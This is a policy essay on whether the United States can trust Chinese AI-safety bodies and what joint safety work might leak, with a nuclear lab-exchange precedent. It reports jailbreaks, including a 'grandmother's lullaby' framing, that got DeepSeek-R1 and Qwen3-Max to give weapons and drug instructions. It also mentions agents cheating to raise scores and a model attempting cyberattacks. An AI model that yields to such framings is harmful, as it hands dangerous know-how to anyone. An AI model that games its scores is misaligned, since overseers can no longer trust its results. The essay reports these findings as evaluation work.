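A promise can be useful even if it reveals little about the party that makes it. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused. A signal shows others what a government wants, whereas a commitment can change what it later does. Supporters of weak agreements can argue that a promise gives other countries a standard to cite when they complain, helps officials who already favoured the policy win arguments at home, and makes breaches visible.

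The 2015 agreement let American officials accuse China of breaking its own word rather than an American rule, as Joyce did. But the clause about intent gave Beijing an easy answer, and the complaints did not stop the hacking. Xi's promise may also have helped Chinese officials who wanted to discipline the army's hackers, since it suited the reforms already under way, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

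The claim about visibility is only half right. Security companies were already watching their customers' networks, so they could see the intrusions in 2014 as well as in 2018. The promise meant that an intrusion they saw could be a breach, but it didn't help them see more. Even so, American companies had perhaps two years of fewer known intrusions. If the promise brought about even a small part of that drop, it was worth making, since the United States gave up very little for it.

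The Biological Weapons Convention did much worse for its first twenty years. It made the Soviet programme illegal, which is why the deaths in Sverdlovsk became an international dispute. But the United States declined to make the formal complaint the treaty allowed, according to Scientific American. The treaty also gave nobody the right to inspect the compound, so it did not expose the breach.

A promise that nobody can check can also do harm if it leads other countries to relax. It is unclear how much the West relaxed after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed in 1972, but for seven years its intelligence agencies had no idea that the Soviet Union was making biological weapons. An AI agreement could do similar harm if one government cut back its own defences because the other had promised to test its models.

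The treaty was more useful to Russian reformers. In April 1992, Yeltsin promised that Russia would adhere to the 1972 convention, so he could present the end of the programme as keeping an old promise instead of giving in to the Americans. He still had trouble getting the military to obey, and as late as 1998 a Russian general told a newspaper that professionals laughed at the story of the accident.

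## Due diligence on a partner's goals, applied to China

Before one company buys another, its lawyers and accountants check who owns the target, how it earns its money and whether it has kept its contracts. A government can do similar due diligence on a foreign partner by checking its identity, incentives, record and conduct before relying on it. In China's case, this can show which Chinese bodies have acted in line with their promises, and on which subjects, but it won't reveal what Chinese leaders privately want.

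The check has five steps:

1. Name the body that will act. A foreign ministry can promise safe models, but a company or laboratory has to test them.
2. Find out what earns that body money, promotion or permission to operate, because its staff will usually do that first.
3. Compare its past promises with its conduct, giving most weight to promises that it could clearly have broken.
4. Look for costly signals, meaning acts that an insincere body would probably have avoided.
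5. State in advance what would change the judgement.

The fifth step guards against the common mistake of holding a view that no evidence can change. An American makes this mistake if they dismiss every Chinese safety document as propaganda but would have read a lack of documents as indifference.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

An American testing office that wanted a Chinese partner would probably start with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), the international network of AI safety institutes initially left China out, and the association was Beijing's way to get into it. CnAISDA's representatives launched it in February 2025, alongside an AI summit in Paris, and described it as China's version of an AI safety institute.

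*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains why comparing CnAISDA with the American and British institutes is misleading. Unlike them, CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organisations, and its Chinese name means "network". Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. It uses an address and a telephone number at Tsinghua. Its leaders include former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet.

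An official from China's main planning agency has publicly confirmed that the government backs the association, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 commentary that draws on the same research. But at the time, the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes it as a loose network without a secretariat.

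The association still exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that campaigns on AI risk, consulted the association's website in April 2026 for *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Tsinghua AIIG reports that a workshop at Shanghai's annual AI conference drew more than 70 people, including members of American and British delegations, and that the association will continue its research on testing and promote safety standards. It is unclear whether the association now has staff or a budget.

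The association can arrange a meeting or pass on a message, but its members would have to do any testing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT both evaluate models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has invited companies to register for its 2026 round. An agreement on joint tests should therefore name the laboratory or CAICT.

Naming the member also matters legally. In March 2025 Washington put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from transferring technology to it. The list allows non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers notes that the limits are unclear for technical subjects like AI, so American researchers may stay away to be safe. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, provides testing services to the arms industry. An American laboratory that sent material to "the association" might not know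 which of these bodies would read it.

Singer and colleagues think the government supports the association mainly because it wants a part in international discussions. The association has imposed no safety requirements on Chinese developers. A 2024 party document called for an "AI safety supervision system", which many observers took to mean a body that would test frontier models, but the association that followed was set up to talk to foreigners.

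The association's scientists may still be sincere. Yao helped start a series of meetings on AI dangers with Yoshua Bengio and others in 2023, well before the association existed, according to Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Singer and colleagues describe several of the association's leaders as genuinely worried about catastrophe. Their worry is good evidence of their own goals, but much weaker evidence of the goals of the ministries that decide how far to listen to them.

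### What the companies promised

In December 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and 14 other Chinese companies signed safety commitments that CAICT released. They promised to attack their own models to find serious dangers, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to give staff responsibility for safety. Much of the wording resembles that of the commitments that companies from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that May. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed in Seoul.

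The most important difference between the two texts for this check is that the Seoul signatories promised to set limits on dangerous capabilities and to say what they would do if a model reached one. The Chinese text has no such promise, though it has more on protecting data and infrastructure, and a line on open-source projects. Singer suggests that such limits might have looked too restrictive while Beijing was encouraging companies to build. Their absence also makes the Chinese promises harder to break. A company could claim to have complied after running one modest test of its model, but not if it had published a limit and then ignored it.

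In July 2025 the companies renewed the commitments under the association's name, with slightly more on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek did not take part, which may be revealing, but it may also have had reasons unrelated to safety.

AI Frontiers found that year that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had done what they promised there. Western companies had a mixed record by the same test. Meta and xAI have at least published frameworks for judging dangerous capabilities, but publishing a framework is easier than following it. Colville of the China Media Project, a critic of Beijing's record, writes that many frontier companies have abandoned the promises they made at summits. An American negotiator who treated broken company pledges as proof of Chinese bad faith would also have to account for several pledges broken by American companies.

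More recent news from China concerns what companies are doing internally. In October, Wagner and Lindblad (2026) reported in *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the safety consultancy Concordia AI, that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot was curbing the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. They also covered DeepSeek's work on agents that cheat to raise their scores. These signs are encouraging and more useful to a customer than a signed pledge. But a company can quietly close a department, and outsiders could more easily hold it to a published limit.

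### Tests of the safeguards

Outsiders can also check a company's conduct without its permission, by trying to get dangerous answers out of its models. In late 2025 Colville and his colleagues tried "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, on DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. One trick was to ask for the answer as a grandmother's lullaby. Both models gave instructions for producing fentanyl, anthrax, cyanide and several explosives, and one attempt took about five minutes. The method that worked on Qwen3-Max had been used on ChatGPT three years earlier, and OpenAI had long since blocked it.

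Colville also found a statistic in DeepSeek's own technical papers showing that jailbreaks succeeded against its model up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. The company says a separate "risk control system" solves the problem, but Colville ran his tests on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably switched on.

His tests have weaknesses. He doesn't say how many prompts failed or how he checked that the recipes were accurate, and he couldn't run the full set on ChatGPT because OpenAI closed his team's accounts after a single prompt. The July 2026 test of Kimi K3 was more systematic, and safeguards failed to stop the model from attempting cyberattacks. CAISI had its own reasons to look for weaknesses, but its British partner shared the conclusion. A Chinese company, a critic of Beijing and two Western governments all found weak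 safeguards, though they had different reasons for looking. Because they tested different models with different methods, their results can't be used to rank the companies.

Colville asks why a country so fond of regulation lags on something so basic. The second step of the check may explain it. The content standard for public chatbots does not cover help with weapons, so a company must block separatist answers to get to market but does not have to block a recipe for anthrax. Failure to close a three-year-old loophole is therefore better evidence of low priority than of bad intent. If so, Beijing could probably improve matters quickly by adding weapons questions with a strict pass mark to a procedure that companies already follow.

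### Who has paid for safety

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the best record in China of working on catastrophic risks. In July 2025 it published a framework, written with Concordia AI, for monitoring and managing the dangers of frontier models. The two organisations then used it to test 18 Chinese and foreign models in seven risk areas. Before that, Chinese evaluators had done little on whether models deceive their operators or could help spread biological and nuclear weapons.

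The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software from the British institute. Jack Clark of Anthropic observed that the laboratory's methods and the risks it studied had moved closer to American and British practice. He had no commercial reason to flatter a Chinese laboratory. Shared software also helps testers in two countries compare results, which they can do only if they ran roughly the same test.

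The work is modest evidence that the laboratory is sincere about its stated goals. The laboratory spent staff time and published findings on its own country's models, but it did not have to give up customers, as a company does when it delays a product. Anthropic made that kind of sacrifice in April 2026 when it kept Claude Mythos from the public. No Chinese developer is known to have made a similar decision, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 despite the model's skill at cyberattacks.

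Moonshot could care about safety and still make this choice. It competes with richer American companies by offering free models, and open-weight models can help defenders as well as attackers. But a laboratory that tests models has little influence if the companies release them regardless of the results.

A government can also make sacrifices for safety, by punishing companies it would prefer to see grow. China revised its Cybersecurity Law in 2025 to include a clause on AI, but the clause added no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China. A standards body also issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. If Beijing fined a leading company or blocked a release because a model helped with weapons, that would be stronger evidence of commitment than either document. No such case is publicly known, and neither is any large, identifiable budget for work on catastrophic risks.

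### Aims that compete with safety

Chinese leaders have been fairly open about what else they want from AI. Colville reads the State Council's 2017 development plan as putting China's international standing first among the benefits, ahead of security and economic growth. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a "strategic lever" in global technological competition. In 2025 the State Council set a target for AI to reach 70% of China's economy and society by 2027.

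Targets like that can weaken safety rules far from Beijing. Colville points out that provincial officials ignored environmental rules for years because their superiors wanted growth. He sees the same danger in self-driving cars. One company planned to put 70,000 of them on the road by 2027. In late 2025 one of its test vehicles hit two pedestrians in Hunan, though China already had safety standards for such cars. One accident is weak evidence, but the history of pollution is stronger evidence, and it is a reason to ask which local officials would enforce an AI rule and what they would lose by doing so.

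**Self-reliance.** Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) describes "greater self-reliance" in science and technology as a basis of the current five-year plan, and celebrates Chinese chips as proof that the country has kept the initiative. This aim does not directly conflict with safety, but it makes China less sensitive to foreign pressure. Such pressure was probably one reason commercial hacking fell around 2015.

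The conflict is sharper for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once it is published. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from the July conference in Shanghai and reproduced by EIN Presswire, calls open source and openness "vital pathways" to inclusive AI. The state broadcaster claims more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-source models, according to 24 Chasa's *Китайският подход задава посоката за глобалното управление на изкуствения интелект* (2026).

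In November 2025 Xi told Asia-Pacific leaders that China would deepen open-source cooperation with the world. China introduced new controls on AI exports in 2026, so Colville goes too far in thinking that this promise made a reversal impossible. But Wagner and Lindblad do not expect the controls to end open-weight releases, and neither should an American negotiator.

The public evidence on military use is poor. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection that Tsinghua researchers published in June 2026, has a chapter on how China and the United States compete and cooperate over military AI. The collection grew out of 14 rounds of Track II talks with the Brookings Institution. Such talks show what Chinese scholars are willing to discuss. China's army belongs to neither the safety association nor the group of companies that made commitments, so their promises do not bind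 it.

**Domestic control.** The content standard already serves this aim. It limits cooperation mainly by taking up testers' time, because a company with a small testing team will have them work first on the questions that decide whether the company can operate.

**Influence over global rules.** On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and many African and Asian states, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. WAICO's stated purpose is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", in the words of Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

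The new organisation operates outside the UN system, which is in tension with China's position that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as reflecting Beijing's ambition to lead on global standards. However, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, as quoted in KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Many poorer countries also have good reasons to join a body that offers them technology and a vote. Colville expects it to promote Chinese products and rules, as earlier Chinese initiatives have. Its first technical standards will be better evidence of whether it does so than its charter is.

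An ulterior motive can still produce real safety work. An expert commentary issued with China's 2025 safety framework gives one purpose as winning "international trust in safety and compliance", so that Chinese AI can expand abroad. Colville takes this as a reason for suspicion, but a company that wants foreign customers to trust its models has good reason to make them safe, provided the customers can tell whether they are. Customers can often detect political censorship or a leaking database, but they are much less likely to notice whether a model would help someone grow anthrax.

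### The view from Beijing

A Chinese official running the same check on the United States would have trouble with the first step. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the chip rule of November 2026, but its press release, BIS (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that Bessent, who leads the AI talks, had pushed the rule through. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump acknowledged the tension between his Treasury and Commerce departments and said he understood both sides.

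The rule closed a gap that Chinese companies had used for years. They could not buy the most advanced American chips, so they rented computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

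The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day. The date may have been an accident of the official publishing schedule. But Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before such meetings, so a Chinese official could reasonably suspect a bargaining tactic.

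American officials also have incentives to be tough on China. BIS lists "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" among its aims, and members of Congress from both parties had accused the Commerce Department of being too lenient. An official who eased a control to help a joint safety project would take a political risk and be unlikely to get credit for it.

On promises and conduct, the Chinese official would notice how often American policy changes:

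| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Suspends for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies |
| January 2026 | Reviews some chip exports to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal |
| October 2026 | Orders federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad, and formally drops the Biden administration's worldwide chip export rule |

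All four decisions came from one administration. Changes between administrations have been larger, ending both Biden's executive order on AI and the channel that followed the Geneva talks.

Even American lawyers found the November rule hard to predict. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export rules. The bureau now maintains that the ban had covered such services for Chinese companies since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A data-centre operator that relied on the old advice may therefore learn that it was breaking the law. A Chinese laboratory deciding whether to rely on an American promise about testing would want to know who could reinterpret that promise.

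The rule costs American companies sales, but it is a poor signal about safety because a government that only wanted to hold China back would accept the same losses. The withholding of Claude Mythos is better evidence, but of one company's priorities rather than Washington's. Beijing would be most convinced by a US government limit on American laboratories, and Trump has shown little interest in one.

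Chinese officials go further and claim that American talk of security serves to contain China. The foreign ministry called the chip rule "economic coercion". In October the commerce ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" with its ban on Chinese AI in federal agencies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Xiao, who favours cooperation, also warns against viewing all of AI governance in terms of "technological containment".

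The chip rule fits part of this charge. It applies to Chinese companies based on where they are headquartered, whether they are building weapons or testing a model's safeguards. But BIS defended the rule on grounds of national security and closing loopholes, not AI safety, and its statement doesn't mention accidents or models that escape control. So the rule is strong evidence that Washington wants to stay ahead, but little evidence that it uses safety talks as a cover.

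Domestic politics may explain the rule better than a plan for containment. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributes the rule to the controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had just resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. Chen Hong, a scholar in Shanghai, told Global Times that "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles" drove American policy. Both men have reasons to criticise the administration, but their agreement is striking. If they are right, Beijing faces a partner that is less hostile than it fears but also less able to stick to a policy.

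A Chinese official applying the fifth step might write down three things to watch. One is whether Washington makes an exception to its export rules for joint safety tests. Another is whether American officials report an embarrassing incident at an American laboratory before the press does. The third is whether the AI dialogue continues if the trade truce lapses, which Ng reports runs until 10 January 2027. If the dialogue did continue, Beijing would have good evidence that Washington valued it for its own sake, and Americans could draw the same conclusion about China.

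### A judgement by body and topic

Singer and colleagues applied the fifth step to China in June 2025, when they wrote that the next month's conference in Shanghai would show how seriously top leaders took frontier risks and whether concrete commitments followed. The leaders have since shown more interest. In July 2026 Xi attended the conference for the first time and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, according to 24 Chasa's *Трябва да гарантираме, че ИИ винаги ще е под човешки контрол* (2026). Concrete commitments have come more slowly. The companies renewed their pledges and the Shanghai laboratory published its tests, but China still has no binding test for the worst dangers.

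The table grades each body on a particular topic, as of early December 2026. "Good" means that an American partner could plan on the body doing what it says. "Fair" means that the partner could rely on it where a failure would do little harm. "Poor" means that the partner should expect little until something changes.

| Body and topic | Grade | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
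| The association's leading scientists, on taking catastrophic risks seriously | Good | Public criticism of a dangerous Chinese release | Silence about a danger that their own tests had found |
| The association, as a point of contact | Fair | A permanent staff and a named duty officer | No answer during a real incident |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, on testing models | Fair to good | An unfavourable report on a leading Chinese model before its release | Dropping the most dangerous risk areas from its tests |
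| Chinese companies, on refusing to help with weapons | Poor | Published limits, and safeguards that withstand simple tricks | Another flagship model that fails to old jailbreaks |
| Chinese companies, on holding back dangerous open-weight models | Poor | One costly delay for a stated safety reason | Release of a model after testers had warned against it |
| The central government, on stopping terrorist misuse | Fair | A compulsory weapons test with a strict pass mark | Removal of such risks from the next national framework |
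| The central government, on slowing its own AI development | Poor | An offer of specific limits | New targets that override existing safety reviews |
| The army, on keeping humans in charge of weapons | Unknown | A published rule naming the decisions that humans must make | Exercises in which machines select and attack targets unaided |

The two grades for companies are the most likely to be out of date, because the detailed comparison of their promises is from 2025 and models change every few months. They also group together companies that behave differently. ByteDance, with its new safety department, may already deserve a better grade than DeepSeek, so a partner choosing between them should repeat the check on each. The central government's "fair" on terrorist misuse is based more on its interests than on its record, since Beijing would suffer from an engineered epidemic as much as anyone.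 The grade is therefore fairly stable, but it applies only to the government's aim. Chinese officials have yet to show whether they would make a popular company delay a model because of this risk.

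## What cooperation can give away

Rivals gain from cooperating only if cooperation removes more risk than it adds. Some projects add more risk than they remove even when both sides are honest, because a partner that keeps every promise can still use what it learns to compete.

Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which a state can lose by cooperating on AI safety:

- **Advancing the frontier for everyone.** Research meant to make models safer may also make them better at other tasks, including dangerous ones.
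- **Helping the rival more.** A country that is ahead may lose part of its lead if its partner gets more use out of the results, or out of the knowledge and equipment it received for the project.
- **Exposing other secrets.** To estimate how badly an AI system could damage a country's computer networks, researchers have to know where those networks are weak.
- **Giving an opening for sabotage.** A partner with access to shared software could hide a backdoor in it.

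One project can advance the frontier and also help a rival. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing did both, though its work was not about safety. In 2015 a team there introduced a way of building very deep neural networks that greatly advanced the field. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Microsoft and other American companies also gained from the research, so it is hard to say which country benefited more.

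### Safety research that makes models more capable

A capability externality is a gain in what AI systems can do that results from research meant to make them safer. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose which of two answers from a model they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then trains the first model to produce answers the second scores highly.

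Without training on human preferences, a language model mostly continues whatever text it receives. This training makes the model less likely to produce something abusive, but also better at following instructions, which is what customers pay for. The method works with any set of preferences. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation, points out that a developer could use it to teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom and equality. Chinese developers have long had the method, so nobody could withhold it now, but the next safety method may also make models both safer and more useful.

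RAND gives two other examples. The first is a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, which a developer could turn into training material for them. The second is mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Researchers hope it will provide evidence that a system is safe enough to use, but in a few cases their discoveries have inspired designs that need less computing. Such designs are no safer, and they are most useful to developers who are short of chips, as Chinese companies are under American export controls. RAND doesn't estimate how often this happens, but "a few cases" suggests that most interpretability research could be shared without much loss.

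Better safety can also encourage people to take more risks. RAND compares it to seatbelts and brakes, which let people drive faster. China's army might use more reliable AI in weapons where a remaining fault could start a crisis. American officials once withheld nuclear locks from Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch. This is a real concern for military systems, but it is not a good argument against all safety work. American forces face the same temptation, and few people would conclude that American laboratories should stop making their models reliable.

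### Four kinds of joint work

Bucknall and colleagues consider how the four risks apply to four kinds of joint work. Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI systems, such as how much computing a training run used. Shared protocols are written procedures, for example for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means the software and computing that safety researchers use. Evaluations are tests of what models can do and how safely they behave. These are their main reasons for and against concern:

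| | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Opens the way to sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification research** | Unlikely when it only confirms a known fact, though some mathematical methods could reveal new properties of a model | Unlikely if the checks cover only what both sides already know | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security | A partner could build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
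| **Shared protocols** | Unlikely, because they record existing knowledge | Unlikely where both sides already know the methods | Avoidable if the drafters leave out sensitive subjects | No access to AI systems, but a state can push for rules that favour its own companies |
| **Infrastructure** | Software for safety research can also speed up other research | Possible, though partners on a shared system might notice | Possible if it builds on national systems, unlikely for general testing software | A partner could misuse shared computing or plant a backdoor |
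| **Evaluations** | Mostly indirect, when developers compete to score well on a hard test | Techniques that bring out a model's best performance can also improve it | Serious for tests of cyberattacks or weapons, slight for tests of bias | Slight for shared question sets, greater when partners get access to models and test systems |

They judge verification research and shared protocols to be easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification checks a claim that somebody has already made, so the work need not produce new knowledge about how to build AI. Writing a protocol mostly means organizing practices that people already agree on. By contrast, infrastructure has many uses, and a good evaluation shows a developer what its model still can't do.

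Verification and protocols, the two easier areas, carry their own risks. A hidden flaw in a verification system would be especially harmful because the other side would trust the false result. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying people to find flaws. Countries can also use protocols to gain a commercial advantage. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese organisations used an international body to promote telecommunications standards that suited them, and how China then used trade rules to justify imposing those standards on foreign companies. They regard this as an exception in a system that mostly works.

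How much cooperation gives away probably depends more on the detail shared than on the area of work. Some evaluations would reveal very little, such as a joint test of whether models give biased answers in Chinese and English. A protocol for protecting model weights could reveal a great deal if each side explained which attacks its current defences fail to stop.

The table also rests on expert judgement. Bucknall and colleagues didn't count leaks from past projects or estimate the damage they did. All 22 authors gave affiliations in Europe or North America, so the assessment lacks a view from inside China of what China might lose. They also chose not to assess the specific benefits of cooperation in each area, so their paper can help a government find low-risk projects but not judge whether a project's benefits outweigh its risks.

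### Sharing a test for biological weapons

Suppose CAISI has a good test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and testers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory want to know whether their own test is as good. CAISI's test includes questions, written by specialists, about the steps where an amateur would normally fail, and a guide to which answers would work. It also includes prompts that bring out the model's best performance, since testing a model below its best would miss dangers, and a record of the tricks that got past each model's safeguards. Some of the questions may draw on intelligence about what terrorists have tried.

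If CAISI handed over everything, the questions and the scoring guide together would come close to a set of instructions. A developer that wanted a dangerous model could use the score to measure its progress. A careless developer might include the questions in its training data, after which the model could do well on the test without being any safer. But CAISI could still share some of it. Bucknall and colleagues don't work through this case, but their reasoning suggests a division like this:

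| Part of the test | Share it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that the test exists, and the general danger it covers | Yes | A rival could guess this |
| How testers report results, such as the number of attempts and the uncertainty | Yes | The other side can judge the quality of the work without seeing a question |
| The threshold for concern, stated as an outcome | Yes | "Novices succeed more often with the model than with a search engine" teaches nobody biology |
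| Prompts that bring out the best performance | Only if already public | They can improve a model at ordinary tasks too |
| The questions and the scoring guide | No | They show which steps matter and how to get past them |
| Safeguard failures | No, except as a private warning to the developer affected | Anyone who learns of a failure can use it until the developer fixes it |
| The intelligence behind the questions | No | It can reveal sources, and what defenders have failed to notice |

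A threshold and a reporting format don't show whether the Chinese test is any good. To find out, each office could run its own secret test on the same ten open-weight models and tell the other only which models crossed the threshold. If a model crossed it on the American test but not on the Chinese one, at least one test would need work, and the offices would know this without sharing any test questions.

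Even this comparison could leak information about the secret questions. A partner could submit several versions of a model, each trained without one part of the biological literature, and learn from the results which knowledge the questions depended on. The offices could prevent this by using only models that are already public and limiting the number of comparisons. Testers might also run their questions in a protected computing environment that hides the questions from the model's owner. Early demonstrations suggest this is possible, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

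### The nuclear weapons laboratories

Rivals have not held official exchanges on AI for long enough to judge how much sensitive information leaks through them. The closest case is in a more sensitive field, nuclear weapons, where scientists from the laboratories that design American weapons met their Chinese counterparts in the 1990s.

*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) says the State Department asked for the meetings in July 1994 to support American arms control policy. Nancy Prindle managed the China projects at Sandia, which took part along with Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. The three American laboratories' main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons.

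The scientists discussed how to guard and account for nuclear material, how to detect secret nuclear tests, and how to control exports. In their largest project, they demonstrated equipment for protecting a vault of nuclear material near Beijing in July 1998. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and the instruments for measuring it, the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software, and each country paid its own costs.

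American officials expected attempts at spying and took the precautions described in *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). A group from several government departments approved every topic. Chinese visitors stayed out of areas where classified work took place, except for the director's office, which they could enter as a courtesy. Americans who went to China travelled in groups with their own interpreters and spoke English even if they knew Chinese. Counterintelligence officers briefed them before each trip and questioned them afterwards.

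The Chinese side was careful too. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of ground vibrations from mining in both countries, which would help monitors tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests refused because it feared the data could reveal how powerful the tests had been. It had reason to worry. AFSA, the American diplomats' association, reports that American visitors to Chinese weapon sites gathered information about the rock and the depth of the test tunnels, which later helped the United States estimate the power of China's weapons more precisely.

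In May 1999 a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox published the Cox Report. In a chapter available on the US government's govinfo site, the committee alleged that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads. It claimed that China used a "mosaic" method, piecing together small facts from spies, publications and conversations with laboratory scientists. *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) quotes the passage on the exchanges, in which the committee wrote that Chinese managers had visited the laboratories to collect intelligence, and that visits and conferences helped China find American scientists worth targeting.

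An earlier episode makes the worry about conferences plausible. Reed writes in *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* that five Chinese visitors at a physics meeting in New Mexico in 1989 seemed to be "jolly academic tourists". Within a year or two, Americans learned that all five were leading weapons scientists. But the American who met their plane and showed them around was the head of technical intelligence at Los Alamos, so the Americans were probably gathering information too.

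Johnston and colleagues replied that the committee had given no evidence that secrets passed through the exchanges, and that the discussions had never come close to anything useful for building weapons. They also found factual errors, such as the committee's claim that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three kinds. The committee had turned to nuclear weapons only in the last two months of its work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999), committee member John Spratt thought it "a reach" to claim that the thefts put China's warhead designs on a par with American ones.

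The critics had interests of their own. Marco Di Capua, who wrote their chapter on the exchanges, worked at Livermore and had taken part in the programme. According to *China* (Kan, 2000), a study for Congress, American intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, and that this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons. That finding makes it hard to believe the Chinese foreign ministry's denial, reported by the Arms Control Association, that the country had ever stolen nuclear secrets.

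The spying was almost certainly real, but no public evidence shows that the exchanges of the 1990s were the channel. The dates make this less likely in the best-known case, because investigators thought the design of the W88, the most advanced American warhead, might have leaked between 1984 and 1988. But the exchanges can't be ruled out, because the committee also alleged a theft from a laboratory in the mid-1990s, the details of which remained secret. A separate government panel could not determine how much China had learned from spying, contact with foreign scientists, publications or its own research.

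Informal contact may have been the greater danger. Kan describes the case of Peter Lee, an American scientist who admitted giving classified information to Chinese weapons scientists on a trip in 1985. In 1997 he gave a lecture in Beijing, which he did not report, about his work for an American company on tracking submarines by radar. His lawyer said that Lee had wanted to help Chinese scientists and improve his reputation in China. Rules about approved topics and escorted visitors do little to stop a scientist from talking too freely on another trip.

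The Cox committee's opponents did not really answer one of its criticisms, that the government had never properly compared the risks and benefits of such exchanges. Without that comparison, officials had little to defend the programme with once the accusations began. Chinese institutions postponed or cancelled joint work in 1999, including a project on detecting nuclear tests. Fifteen years later, the physicist Hui Zhang was still arguing for a restart with "less sensitive activities", according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

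AI secrets could be harder to protect than warhead designs. Johnston and colleagues argue that stolen design data would be of limited use to China without nuclear tests. An AI developer can test a new idea within hours of hearing it, and a valuable idea may be short enough for a researcher to give away in casual conversation. Bucknall and colleagues mention that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks.

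### Cooperation that is already happening

From 2017 until the data end in 2022, American authors on AI safety worked with partners in China more often than with those in any other foreign country. Hundreds of people therefore already exchange ideas without an agreement between their governments. The data don't show how later tensions affected these partnerships. They also classify authors by where they work, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American.

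China learns no more from a published paper than everyone else does. The risk comes from what co-authors tell each other before publication or leave out of the paper. Universities in many countries ask researchers to check a partner's identity, military links and place on any sanctions list. Bucknall and colleagues object that few of these checks cover the particular technology. A scientist could complete them all without asking whether a safety project would also make models more capable.

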